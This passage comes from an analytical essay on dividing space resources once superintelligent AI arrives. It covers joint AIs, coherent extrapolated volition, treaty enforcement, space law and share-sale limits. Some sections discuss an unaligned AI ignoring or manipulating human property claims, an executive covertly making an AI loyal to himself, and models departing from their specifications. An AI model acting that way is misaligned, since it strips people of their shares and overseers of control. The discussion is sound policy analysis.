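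The number of principals therefore matters a great deal. A joint AI built by two governments would count a shared good only twice, once for each government. If both had linear values, like the galaxy owners, the AI would put resources into the good only if the governments valued it on average at least half as much as their own projects. Two governments that didn't first add up their citizens' wishes could easily neglect something that billions of people cared about a little.

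These results depend on people's preferences. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their money to good causes regardless of how much good it does, so coordination wouldn't change what they spend. Others may spend on shared goods only after they tire of private luxuries. Dividing resources equally among ten billion such people, with no coordination or power to tax, could leave shared goods with less money than a dictator with the same preferences would give them, because ten billion people have far more private wants to satisfy first.

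Shared aims can also be bad. Forethought mentions that people might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively. A joint AI would carry out that wish as efficiently as it would a kinder one.

### Harm inside one's own territory

With separate shares, an owner can also use his resources for things that others find appalling, such as tormenting digital minds, unless a general rule forbids it. A joint AI would weigh his wish against other people's objections. If he gains 1 unit of utility and 99 other principals each lose 0.1, total utility falls by 8.9, so the AI would refuse.

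The protection depends entirely on who objects. If only five of the others mind, they lose 0.5 between them and the AI lets him go ahead. The AI doesn't count the victims' own suffering, because they aren't principals. The parties could make digital minds principals too, but this would bring back the difficulties about copies. A general rule against torture, like the one in *AI 2040*, would protect the victims more dependably under either arrangement.

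### What people would want on reflection

An AI that follows agreed shares or weights acts on people's wishes as they are. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that an AI should instead carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we would wish to be. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred really wants box B.

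The AI would extrapolate every living person's wishes in this way, act where those wishes agreed, and leave other matters open. The strength of a wish would count as well as the number of people who held it, so a firm wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about.

Unlike Critch's AI, such an AI wouldn't give people more influence for forecasting well. Bob's better-informed self would already know that the survey had found microbes, so Bob wouldn't lose influence for his mistake.

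One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give people no reason to fight over the AI's starting goals. In a later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he compares these people to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, but both might agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. Similarly, people could agree now on a procedure for an AI that others will build later, while nobody knows what the procedure will recommend.

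This is a good argument for people who trust that they would fare well under reflection, but a government that wants supremacy has reason to expect that it would fare badly. Counting every living person equally would also give Americans about 4 per cent of the influence, so the United States, the country most likely to lead, would have to give up nearly all of its advantage.

Yudkowsky rejected the idea of starting by giving individuals control of their own separate domains. He argued that a collective process could later decide to create such domains, but people who started with them could not return to a collective decision. Any mistake in the rules between domains would be permanent. This is a strong objection to Inheritance Day, though it is weaker against shares that expire.

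A collective process has dangers too. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if 90 per cent of humanity, even on reflection, chose a world in which they had rights but could create and hurt artificial people. He tentatively proposes a veto based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. After a veto, the AI would start again, excluding any part of people's wishes that would lead them to ignore others' welfare if they had the power. This might prevent the worst outcomes, but it gives the contributors a privilege that the original proposal was meant to deny them.

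Malicious people could also gain from the way the AI settles conflicts. In one suggested method, a kind of parliament, everyone bargains on the assumption that if talks fail, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good outcome is good. For the other 99 per cent, failure is worth at best 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than having nothing, so they would give up all the resources in return for a promise not to build the hell. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this observation and agrees that it rules out random dictatorship as a starting point. Any principals who set their weights by what each could threaten to do would face the same problem.

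Yudkowsky would include only living humans, partly because a simple boundary is easier to agree on, and would let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include anyone else. Digital minds and people not yet born would therefore have no direct influence on the AI's objective. People who believe that these later minds have claims of their own would have to trust the living to recognise those claims.

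### What each arrangement demands of alignment

| Arrangement | What has to work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | Each owner's AI obeys its owner, and something enforces the borders | One owner's AI escapes control and attacks the others |
| Fixed weights | One AI learns every principal's wishes and puts them on a common scale | The AI misunderstands one principal and neglects it everywhere |
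| Shifting weights | The AI also learns each principal's starting beliefs and makes reliable observations | A principal lies about its beliefs or stages the evidence |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The AI predicts what billions of people would want after much more thought | The AI acts on a wrong prediction that nobody can check |

Separate shares place the fewest demands on each AI, but they require a great many AIs to work. With a joint AI, only one has to work, although its failure would affect everyone. Critch and Russell describe aligning an AI with even one person as already very difficult.

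Yudkowsky thinks coherent extrapolated volition is far too hard for a first attempt, since even the phrase "know more" is complicated and involves value judgements. He would first build an AI limited to specific tasks, use it to get out of immediate danger, and build the more ambitious one afterwards. Checking the result would also be awkward. He suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built such an AI and looked at its plans, they might have rejected them for containing too few glorious deaths in battle, but if they hadn't looked, they might have missed a fatal error. He considers letting one person see the outcome and answer only yes or no.

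These difficulties are a reason to start with the simpler arrangement on a small scale. In Forethought's second example, people who cooperate still spend 1 per cent of their resources on their own basic needs. The parties could hand out about that much as separate shares and leave the rest undivided until they trusted an AI to combine their wishes. This would keep most resources open to a collective decision, provided nobody seized them first.

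## Whether early entitlements would hold

Suppose the United States and China agree to share everything equally while each has an even chance of winning, as in Forethought's model. If the United States later becomes 99 per cent sure that it could take everything, it would do better by breaking the agreement, because it would prefer an equal split only while its chance of winning is below about 92 per cent.

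Early agreements face a commitment problem, because the party that pulls ahead has the most to gain from breaking the deal just when nobody can punish it. Countries usually honour agreements partly because they fear sanctions and a bad reputation, but Forethought points out that such threats mean little to a country about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The other side can foresee this, so it may refuse to sign, or may attack while it still has some chance of winning.

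### Growing in step

One answer is to replace a single large promise with many small ones. Both sides would grow while roughly keeping the balance they agreed on, and each would retaliate if the other grew too fast.

A simple repeated game shows when this could work. Suppose cooperation is worth 3 a year to each side, while cheating is worth 5 to the cheat in the first year and 1 in every later year, because the other side retaliates. If a side values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff this year, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is a half or more, so even fairly impatient governments would keep the deal.

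Now suppose there is a probability *k* that cheating proves decisive, in which case the cheat gets 5 every year from then on and nobody can retaliate. Cooperation then requires

δ(1 − *k*) ≥ 1/2.

If *k* is one in four, δ has to be at least two-thirds. If *k* is above a half, no amount of patience is enough. The agreement therefore has to prevent either side from winning through a single violation.

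Nuclear arms control had the same aim. Under the SALT and START treaties, Washington and Moscow limited their arsenals and checked on each other with satellites and on-site inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles. Forethought suggests that two AI powers might likewise want each side to be able to disable the other's systems. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues developed a version of this idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

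By the reasoning in Salib and Goldstein's war example, a party that is certain to lose can keep no more than the fraction of resources it could destroy. To protect a half share, the weaker side must be able to destroy half of all resources even after it has fallen behind, while a tenth share requires only the ability to destroy a tenth. Terms that favour the likely winner are therefore easier to enforce, though less fair.

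The precedent is only partly reassuring. Missile silos are easy to count from orbit, but Forethought concedes that a country might secretly build up the technology it needed to break away. Inspectors would also have much less time to catch cheating. The table shows how many times larger than its rival a cheat would be when caught, if it doubled its capacity twice as often as the agreement allows.

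| Agreed doubling time | Noticed after a month | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years (roughly today's economy) | 1.003 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 1 year | 1.06 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 month | 2 | 64 | 4,096 |

Yearly inspections that would be ample at today's rate of growth would be useless in an economy that doubled every month. Governments can also openly withdraw from an agreement, as the United States did in 2002 when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after giving six months' notice.

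### Renegotiating in stages

Forethought suggests that the parties first divide only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and commit to negotiating over the rest near the end of that period. It cites as a precedent the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

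The Antarctic Treaty has lasted well. Seven countries had claimed territory there, and the treaty froze their claims without accepting or rejecting them. Around the time the treaty first became open to review, after 30 years, the parties agreed to ban mining. But countries have had little temptation to break the treaty, because controlling Antarctica would not have let any of them take over the world, and mining there would have been very expensive.

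A party that has pulled ahead by the time of the review will demand better terms. Suppose the United States is then 95 per cent likely to win a contest for the remaining 10,000 units. If the two countries split the surplus equally, China gets about 1,850 units, compared with 5,000 under a permanent deal signed when each side was equally likely to win. If the United States is 99 per cent likely to win, China gets about 440. Both governments would know this years in advance, and might race for the stronger position as the expiry date approached. Forethought accepts that the original deal could then collapse too.

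### AI systems that bind their builders

A government could let an AI control retaliation and carry it out even when doing so no longer served any purpose. The Soviet Union had a cruder system of this kind, known as Dead Hand, for launching its missiles after a nuclear strike on its leadership. An AI could limit its response to a small penalty when the violation was small. A government could also build an AI able to damage the government's own assets if the government broke the deal, and let its rival inspect the AI.

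The rival would have to establish what the AI would do in a crisis that had never happened, and no current inspection method can show that. The rival would also have to be sure that there was no second, secret AI without the same restrictions.

An automatic system could also retaliate by mistake. If it had a 1 per cent chance each year of retaliating against a violation that hadn't occurred, the chance of at least one such error in 50 years would be about 40 per cent. Making the system easier to switch off could prevent some of these errors, but a government that could switch it off would not be bound by it.

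### A joint enforcer or a joint project

The two countries could instead build an enforcer together. Forethought imagines an impartial military controlled by AI systems that uphold the agreement and otherwise keep order. It wouldn't have to be stronger than both countries combined, since it could side with the victim.

Suppose military strength adds up, the United States has 60 units and China has 40, and each hands over the same fraction to an enforcer. Once each has given a sixth, the enforcer and China together can match what the United States has left. If the split were 90 to 10, each would have to give 44 per cent. Building an enforcer therefore requires a smaller share of each country's strength while the race is still close, though nobody will have tested one at that stage.

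A human world police force powerful enough to enforce an agreement would be a major target for political capture, because whoever controlled it would control everyone else. Forethought thinks this is less of a problem for AI systems that both sides design, since these could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. If the designers were wrong about that, neither country would be strong enough to correct the systems.

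States can go further and merge some of their policies or projects. The early members of the European Union gradually combined their trade policy and competition rules, and many later adopted a single currency, partly so that dependence on one another would make war unthinkable. Forethought cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop frontier AI jointly. If there is only one project, neither power can pull ahead with its own.

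In theory, that is the most attractive of these ideas, because it would remove the temptation rather than punish those who gave in to it. But the leading country would have to share its best secrets at the start, and either country could keep a hidden project in reserve. Mutual dependence also makes leaving harder but not impossible, as Britain showed when it left the European Union in 2020.

Forethought is "fairly unsure" whether any of these methods would work, though it is more hopeful than not. It notes that the parties could combine several of them. Its hope depends heavily on AI tools that don't yet exist, but the early bargaining it argues for would require governments to sign before those tools have a track record. Leaders may also find the most promising tools too strange to trust.

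### Promises of income that doesn't exist yet

Private parties can use the courts, so two people who bet on the future of space don't need to threaten each other to enforce the bet. If they stake money they already have, a third party can hold it in escrow until one of them wins. But escrow can't hold future wealth, and how much that matters depends on how people come to own space resources.

If governments auction the resources, people will buy them with wealth they hold today. Two people could each bet $10,000 now, under a contract that is ordinary apart from its subject, and expect the winner to buy twice as many stars as either stake would have bought alone.

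The precedent is radio spectrum, which nobody could legally own in the early twentieth century. When Ronald Coase argued in 1959 for selling rights to use it, a member of the Federal Communications Commission asked him whether this was a big joke. The first American auction, in 1994, raised more than $600 million. Later auctions have raised tens of billions, and companies now routinely trade the licences. Forethought imagines a new mobile phone company betting with an established one before anyone knew whether there would be auctions, but knows of no such bet.

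The example shows that an asset can go from seeming absurd to being valuable within a working lifetime. It is weaker evidence about enforcement, because a government can find and shut down an unlicensed transmitter on its own territory but can't enforce a claim in another solar system that way.

If governments hand out the resources, present wealth may be too small to matter. Suppose Annie has savings of $10,000 and the state later gives every citizen a $1 million certificate for a fraction of some stars. Even if she bets all her savings, she is betting less than 1 per cent of her eventual wealth. To bet more, she has to promise part of the certificate before it exists.

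Forethought says that in most common-law countries, people generally can't assign income they expect from a contract that doesn't exist yet. An assignment transfers a right, and they don't have that right until the contract is made. Even after the government had confirmed that it would distribute a guaranteed income, the law would limit how much of it recipients could sign away, for their own protection.

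Judges have sometimes been more flexible than this suggests. In *Tailby v Official Receiver* (1888), the House of Lords upheld an assignment of debts that a business's customers would owe in future, because the other party had given something in return. But a working business can expect customers, whereas Annie would be promising part of a scheme that no government had adopted. Forethought concludes that courts today wouldn't recognise a deal that depended on whether such a scheme would ever exist. Annie and her partner would have to enforce it privately, and would face the great powers' problem on a small scale, since the loser would have most reason to refuse payment when the most was at stake.

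**If the resources stay in common ownership**, or owners may not transfer them, people have nothing to stake except influence. Most democracies forbid people to sell their votes, but swapping votes is effectively legal in the United States, and legislators do it routinely. Two citizens might therefore agree that if some theory proved correct, the first would support the second's preferred use of the stars, and if it didn't, the second would support the first's. Forethought knows of no precedent for a conditional swap like this but guesses that the law would allow it. With a secret ballot, neither citizen could check whether the other had kept the bargain.

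### What space law allows in late 2026

All three cases assume that somebody has the authority to sell or distribute space, but no government has that authority under present law. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating any part of space and leaves all of it free for every state to explore and use. Countries and companies keep ownership of whatever they launch or build there, but building on a site does not give them ownership of the ground.

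Governments that wanted to carry out Inheritance Day would probably have to amend the treaty. An amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, and it binds only those that do. A party can also withdraw on a year's notice, and a year's delay would matter little to a country that expected to gain control of the solar system. The treaty also prohibits military bases and fortifications on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so stationing Drexler's active shields or a joint enforcer there would require a change in the law.

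The dispute over private claims is partly about a treaty clause that makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. According to an article in *The Space Review*, the clause means that companies are under the same ban on appropriation as national space agencies. Rand Simberg of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, reads the treaty as banning only national appropriation, according to Common Wealth. The stricter reading seems more natural, because a state that kept other people off a company's asteroid would be treating it much like its own territory.

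A 2015 provision in *National and Commercial Space Programs*, the part of the US federal code that covers space, lets American citizens own, use and sell any space resource they obtain, subject to the country's international obligations. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have also passed laws on commercial use of space resources. Another article in *The Space Review* objects that the American definition of a resource, which covers anything non-living in its natural place in space, could include land. That would be hard to reconcile with the treaty, though a miner could probably "obtain" land only by digging it up.

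In an April 2020 order, the US president declared that the United States does not regard space as a global commons and directed American diplomats to oppose any attempt to treat the 1979 Moon Agreement as binding on everyone. The agreement would put lunar resources under an international regime that shared the benefits, but only 17 countries had ratified it by Common Wealth's 2025 count, and none was a main space power.

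The American position has spread through the Artemis Accords, which eight countries signed in October 2020. The number of signatories had reached 77 as of 19 October 2026, according to Shaw's *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (2026). They accept that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation, and they can declare "safety zones" around their operations. But the accords are not binding. They neither amend the treaty nor create a body to enforce it, according to Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026).

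The distinction between territory and resources works fairly well for a mine on the Moon. It would fail for the self-copying machines Drexler envisioned, because a machine that takes apart a whole asteroid has extracted all of it and left no territory to argue over. A company could also surround the Sun with solar panels and capture most of its light without claiming any celestial body. Other countries could object that it had left them nothing to use, but they would have no automatic right to take the complaint to a court. The current law comes close to homesteading, the race that advocates of pre-allocation want to prevent.

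Negotiators have not settled even the narrower question of mining in space. A United Nations working group met in April 2026 to discuss draft principles on space resources and hopes to reach consensus by 2027. According to Space Renaissance International, an observer at the talks, the clauses still in dispute in October 2025 included one stating that extraction is not inherently appropriation. The principles would be recommendations rather than a treaty. They concern how to use resources and do not address how to divide the cosmic endowment.

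President Trump declared in September 2026 that the Moon belongs to the United States. Lezhneva (2026), writing in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, notes that this contradicts international law but reflects a real contest with China and Russia for the most promising sites. The declaration doesn't create a legal title, but it suggests that a leading power might treat the ban lightly. In *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*, Pultarova (2026) reports that some researchers want a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon because they worry about damage to the lunar environment. A moratorium would also allow time to negotiate over ownership.

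### Would superintelligence respect the titles?

Clearer law might make no difference. In *On owning galaxies*, published in January 2026, Simon Lermen argues that property rights are entries in government databases and depend on the power that backs them. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. A superintelligence would be stronger than every government that now enforces property law. Lermen thinks human survival is fragile, and that property is even more fragile because it depends on human survival.

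Eliezer Yudkowsky likened the belief that such an AI would care about human titles to writing "I own you" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued at greater length in his response to Trammell and Patel. He agreed that their conclusion about inequality follows from their assumptions, but said they had left several of these unstated. He saw no reason to expect that people would remain the main owners of capital, invest sensibly among minds far cleverer than their own, and have their property respected at any scale, as those assumptions require.

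These critics claim that an unaligned AI, pursuing its own aims, would ignore human titles. They separately claim that whoever controlled an aligned AI would ignore them too.

The first is hard to dispute, at least for an AI with ambitious aims and no equals. Lermen adds that even an AI that nominally respected contracts could persuade people to sign everything away. If there were many such AIs, they might respect one another's property but not humans', contrary to what Assadi expects. Scott Alexander, who defends taking property rights seriously as one possibility, agrees that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned.

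The risk that an unaligned AI takes everything is an objection to every plan for the future, including equal shares, common ownership and a long reflection. If the chance of this is 50 per cent, an expected share of 25 stars becomes 12.5, but everybody else's share halves as well, so the comparison between rules of division stays the same. The risk matters more to someone choosing between working on alignment and drafting a scheme for owning galaxies, because the scheme is worthless without alignment.

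The second claim is more damaging, since it applies even if engineers solve the technical problem. Lermen imagines a chief executive with an AI loyal to him, whose board reminds him of its legal right to dismiss him. Lermen sees no reason why the executive would leave. Mowshowitz argues that once people have no economic or military value, whatever they receive is charity. If so, people could only ask those in charge for their equal share under Inheritance Day.

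Alexander replies that nobody may ever have such personal control. AI companies train their models to follow a published specification, and he expects future specifications to tell the AI to serve users well, obey the law and defer to some corporate or government board. To make the AI loyal to himself instead, an executive would have to win over or deceive his safety staff, the rest of the company and the government. Alexander doubts that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, could manage it, given how many of the company's safety researchers have criticised him, left and founded competitors. The people whose cooperation he needed would mostly be rich, and would want their money to keep its value.

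Others in the discussion were less confident. An executive could appoint loyal people over several years, as Stalin did, or keep the power to replace the specification and do so at the last moment. Alexander's argument also applies better to one man seizing power than to a whole company deciding to favour itself over everyone outside. And models don't always follow their specifications now. Alexander has identified real obstacles to a seizure of power, but they exist within a few organisations, and outsiders would have to trust that they hold.

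A small ruling group might still want some form of property, because its members would need a way to divide control among themselves. One commenter suggested that a company's board could instruct its AI to give each shareholder a region of space in proportion to their shares. They thought this worth considering but put its probability at only 1 or 2 per cent, and gave more than 90 per cent to outcomes in which the AI ignores property rights. The writer Tomas Bjartur objected that people who had conspired to take over the world would more naturally split it equally among themselves.

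Lermen also argues that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived. This argument counts heavily against dividing space by present wealth or company shares, but much less against equal shares, which a benevolent AI might choose anyway.

The point about control applies most to plans that distribute titles but leave a few people in control of the machines. An agreement on who may instruct the AI, and who can veto a change to its instructions, addresses the danger more directly, provided the parties make it while the builders still need other people's chips, money or consent. Titles could then support that agreement. If the public already regarded an equal division as settled, engineers or officials who were asked to help a small group take everything would at least know they were being asked to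 help steal other people's shares.

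## Limits on selling and committing shares early

Even if governments and courts uphold every title, people can lose their shares by selling them. Suppose a woman sells her claim for $1,000 and it turns out to be worth $50,000. She could buy it back in ten years if she had a job and saved $5,000 a year, but once AI has made her labour worthless, she has only what is left of the $1,000.

Forethought points out that regret alone is no reason to interfere. Someone who loses a fair bet will wish they hadn't made it, but may still think it was sensible at the time. The worry is about people who later see that they reasoned badly. They may have been impatient, felt pressed into selling, or failed to imagine what they would want so much wealth for.

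### What Russians did with their vouchers

In October 1992 Russia began giving every citizen, including children, a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Quiet Start for Russia's Privatization*, 150 million people would each get one with a face value of 10,000 roubles, then about $40. Holders could use the voucher to bid for shares, put it into an investment fund or sell it. The leaflet that came with it, quoted in Gateway to Russia's *How privatization changed the Soviet economy 30 years ago*, warned that people who sold were missing out.

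The Moscow Times' *Privatization Gets Off to Slow Start* cites an informal newspaper poll in which as many as 80 per cent of those asked planned to sell their vouchers anyway. By early November, vouchers were trading at a little over 4,000 roubles, or about $10. Green Left's *Yeltsin's 'people's capitalism' scheme aids mafia*, a hostile account, describes a street buyer who paid the equivalent of $3.

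The vouchers' price in roubles later rose a great deal, but much of the rise was inflation. The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked* gives a price of nearly 50,000 roubles on 25 March 1994 and 20,000 on 1 June, roughly $28 and $10 at the exchange rates of the time. At $10 each, all 150 million vouchers were worth only $1.5 billion.

The price was low partly because vouchers usually bought only a minority stake. The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization* explains that workers and managers could take 25 per cent of their company free, or 51 per cent for 1.7 times its book value. Usually 29 per cent went to voucher auctions, so insiders often controlled a company whatever outsiders bid.

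In June 1994, as the scheme was ending, The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* reported a poll in which 46 per cent of people had invested their vouchers, 30 per cent had sold them for cash, 12 per cent had given them away and 12 per cent had done nothing. If the poll is right, Forethought overstates the number of sellers when it says that most people sold almost immediately for trivial sums. But investing did not guarantee a better result, since some unlicensed funds collapsed and their directors disappeared with the money.

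Opinions at the time were mixed. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, called privatisation the country's most successful reform and reported that more than 60 per cent of Russians supported it. The *Moscow Times* acknowledged that many Russians thought the voucher scheme had failed, but considered it too early to say so. It expected shares in oil and gas companies to reward those who had invested.

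A few bankers gained control of several of Russia's largest oil companies. Under the loans-for-shares policy, which began in 1995, the government borrowed from banks against its stakes in major companies and didn't repay the loans. *Implementation of privatization after 1994* stresses that this policy was separate from the vouchers, although people came to see the two as one corrupt failure. The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians* describes a public with little idea how a handful of well-connected billionaires came to own so much.

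Russia's privatization is weaker evidence for a ban on sales than it first appears. A ban would have stopped people from selling a voucher for $3, but managers would still have had privileged access to shares in their own companies, and bankers would still have acquired the oil companies.

The Russian case is better evidence against the hope of a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* that buyers would have too little money to acquire most people's claims on space. Russian buyers had very little money compared with what was for sale, so the price was low, and nearly a third of people sold at that price.

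In Poland, professionally managed funds held company shares on behalf of citizens. Peterson and colleagues describe how the government kept some shares in the enterprises it privatised, gave some to employees and distributed the rest among competing funds. Each enterprise had one fund that was mainly responsible for modernising it. The 27 million people who took part received vouchers that worked like shares in a mutual fund. This gave Poles a small part of many companies even if they knew nothing about business, whereas Russians had to pick a company or find an honest fund themselves.

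Peterson and colleagues offer this as a possible model for space but don't report what the Polish vouchers were later worth. The design helps people who know little about particular companies, and it would work equally well for people who know little about particular stars. It does less for people who need cash, because they can also sell a share in a fund too cheaply.

### Making people wait

Peterson and colleagues compare their proposed trust to the trusts that wealthy parents set up for children too young to manage money. People would get part of their share at once, which they could trade freely, and the rest gradually.

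A trust can help even if its beneficiaries keep selling their shares as soon as they receive them. Suppose a full share sells for $1,000 this year and the price doubles every year. Someone who sells it all now gets $1,000. If a trust instead releases a tenth each year for ten years, starting now, and she sells each tenth on the day it arrives, she gets about $102,000. But prices may not rise. If the price halved every year, she would get about $200 through the trust.

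These limits would mainly hurt people in immediate need. In this example, a family that had lost its wages could raise only $100 in the first year. It would be tempted to sell the later instalments in advance, so the law would have to let it keep them even after it had taken a buyer's money. American law already allows trusts with "spendthrift" clauses, which stop beneficiaries from signing away payments they have not yet received.

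A waiting period is simpler, since people hold their whole share from the start but can't sell it for some years. The AI Futures Project considers one in its supplement on space but concedes it is somewhat paternalistic. Waiting would prevent panic selling and give people time to learn what their shares might be worth. But if every waiting period ended on the same day, millions of people might sell at once and drive down the price. Staggering the end dates would reduce that risk.

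Russia, by contrast, made its vouchers expire, so people had to act before they knew much about the companies. When President Yeltsin extended the deadline in November 1993, the price of a voucher rose 50 per cent in a day, according to The Moscow Times. Buyers had presumably been paying less because the vouchers were about to become worthless. Claims on space should at least not expire because their owners were slow to use them.

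### Caps, tests and voided sales

Forethought thinks a cap on early deals may be more robust than the other safeguards it considers. If nobody could commit more than, say, 10 per cent of their eventual claim, even the most foolish person would keep 90 per cent. The cap would have to apply to all of a person's early deals combined. If people could instead sell a tenth of their remaining share every year, they could have less than a tenth of their original share after 22 years.

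A cap also limits good bargains. In the earlier example of a bet on a moral theory, Ava could raise the good she expected to do from 545 to 5,000 by selling all 50 units that she would own if the theory was wrong. Under a 10 per cent cap she could sell only 5, which at the same odds would buy her 45 and raise the good she expected to do to about 990. The cap would also limit insurance. Annie had promised Bob 8 of the 10 units that she would own if total resources turned out small, but under the cap she could promise only 1, and both of them would lose most of the benefit.

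Forethought also suggests capping how much any one person may own. If nobody could hold more than a thousand people's shares, there would always be at least eight million owners. The cap wouldn't stop people from selling their shares for too little, but it would prevent the extreme concentration that Russians saw, provided officials could catch buyers who hid behind friends and shell companies.

Another safeguard is to let people trade only if they pass a test showing that they understand the deal. Forethought would like the test to screen for good judgement as well, but expects people to disagree about how strict it should be, as they do with euthanasia and organ donation. A test may also fail to protect someone with no income, who can understand that a claim might be worth a fortune in thirty years and still need the money this month. If mainly rich and well-connected people passed, few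 others could profit from early trade.

Courts could instead cancel bad deals afterwards. They can already release people from contracts made under duress or on grossly unfair terms, but poor judgement alone isn't enough. Forethought suggests broader grounds for cancelling early deals over space, perhaps with AI helping the judges. The parties could also agree in advance that a future AI model may void their contract if it finds that the deal was ill-conceived when they made it. The law could require such a clause, since the people most likely to make a terrible deal probably won't ask for the clause themselves.

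It is hard to tell a seller's mistake from bad luck. Suppose a claim has a one in ten chance of being worth $100,000 and is otherwise worth $1,000. A buyer who doesn't mind risk would pay up to $10,900. But if judges cancelled the sale and refunded the price whenever the claim proved valuable, no buyer would offer more than $1,000. Sellers who understood the gamble and still wanted to sell would lose most of the price they could have got.

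Cancellation also becomes harder with time. The seller may have spent the money and have no wages to repay it with, and the buyer may have resold the star. One forum commenter expects that if galaxies sold too cheaply, whoever held power a thousand years later would declare the auction unfair and undo the trades. Fear of such a political reversal would also push prices even lower.

### Shares that nobody may sell

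In a July 2026 forum post, a critic of *AI 2040* wants a complete ban on selling claims. The critic thinks that years of life grow in proportion to resources, and objects that letting the wealthy buy other people's claims would make unequal lifespans permanent.

*AI 2040*'s defenders can reply that even the poorest person would be rich by today's standards. The critic answers that rich countries have mostly ended famine and plague, but poor people there still die because they can't afford medicine or a home. Future poverty would be milder but would still cause deaths that more resources could have prevented. The critic also fears that politicians would drop the condition about everyone being rich and remember only that experts had called a permanent underclass acceptable.

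Under the proposed ban, people could not sell their share, borrow against it or grant a thousand-year lease on it. The critic notes that the law already forbids people to sell their organs or themselves, and that Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. One attraction of the ban is that it takes nothing from existing owners and only stops them from buying what everybody else has received.

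If resources extend life at that rate, selling a whole share for a few comforts would be a terrible mistake, and there is a strong case for protecting people from it. But this doesn't show that a well-informed person should be barred from selling a tenth of theirs. Unlike a slave, who loses all freedom, someone who sold a tenth of a galaxy would still have nine-tenths of an immensely long life, by the critic's own reckoning. A cap on how much of a share people can sell would prevent the worst losses and still allow smaller sales.

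A strict ban on transfers would also stop parents from giving part of their share to a child. Under Inheritance Day, people born later are supposed to live on what their parents provide, so the ban would leave them with nothing unless it exempted gifts or society kept a reserve.

A ban would also prevent gains from trade. In the earlier example of near and far stars, A and B each had a share worth 0.5 when both held half of each kind, and trading raised this to 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. Under a ban, both would stay at 0.5. The critic doubts that resources would lie idle, since an owner with no better idea could mine them and send the output home. That may be true of an asteroid, but cargo from even the nearest large galaxy would take at least 2.5 million years to arrive.

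The law could allow exchanges of one star for another and forbid only sales for cash. Officials would then have to judge whether each exchange was fair, because an owner could disguise a sale by swapping a bright star for a dim one and secretly taking the difference in cash.

It might be better to make the income from the stars inalienable, rather than the stars themselves. People would own equal, unsaleable shares in a common pool, and its managers could trade stars and lease them to builders. This is closer to the critic's example of Social Security, which protects a stream of payments but still lets people sell land and factories. It also resembles the Polish funds, except that nobody could sell their shares. However, the managers would be powerful, and owners who couldn't sell would have no easy way to punish bad ones.

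### Selling without a sale

Any ban has to cover arrangements that amount to a sale, most obviously leases. If investors value a payment next year at roughly 5 per cent less than one today, a 50-year lease is worth about 91 per cent as much to them as permanent ownership. In an economy where capital returned 100 per cent a year, a three-year lease would be worth 87.5 per cent of the value of permanent ownership. A rule against thousand-year leases would prevent very little, because a poor owner could sell most of a star's present value through a three-year lease.

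On the critic's view, this may not matter much, because the owner would get the star back with nearly all its fuel, and so nearly all the years of life the fuel could support. But the tenant might use those three years to become too powerful to evict.

An owner could also appoint a company to manage the star forever in return for a fixed payment, or borrow money and promise to repay it from the star's income. Courts could refuse to enforce such promises, but the parties might not need a court. Forethought hopes that AI systems will be able to judge private bargains and help people make binding commitments. An owner could use the same technology to build an AI that hands over everything the star produces and ignores any later change of mind.

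People who sell illegally usually get less, because buyers pay less when they risk losing everything. Bans on organ sales have not stopped people in desperate need from selling kidneys on the black market. A ban on selling stars would deter many buyers, but it might leave the poorest sellers with worse terms.

The right limits depend largely on whether people need to sell. If governments distributed claims before starting to pay something like the citizen's dividend in *AI 2040*, they could forbid sales until the payments began and allow limited sales afterwards. In the meantime, they would have to support people who had lost their wages, because those people couldn't sell their claims to buy food.

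## How expected shares affect racing and safety work

A rule for dividing resources can affect what people do years before there is anything to divide, because they act on what they expect to get. Evan Hubinger, whose forum post raised the problem of future people, thinks that anyone with an aligned superintelligence should simply ask it how to divide things. He wrote the post to get people thinking about the question now, because a future reward can't motivate anyone who doesn't expect it.

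According to Lermen's *On owning galaxies*, some serious people already expect that OpenAI shares will soon be tradable for moons and galaxies. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to buy AI shares and to want OpenAI to win.

### Four rules and what they encourage

Hubinger considers four ways to divide everything. One is in proportion to control of AI and other existing resources, which is roughly what happens if AI companies' profits go to their owners. He objects that people who expect this rule will try to control as much AI as they can and neglect aligning it.

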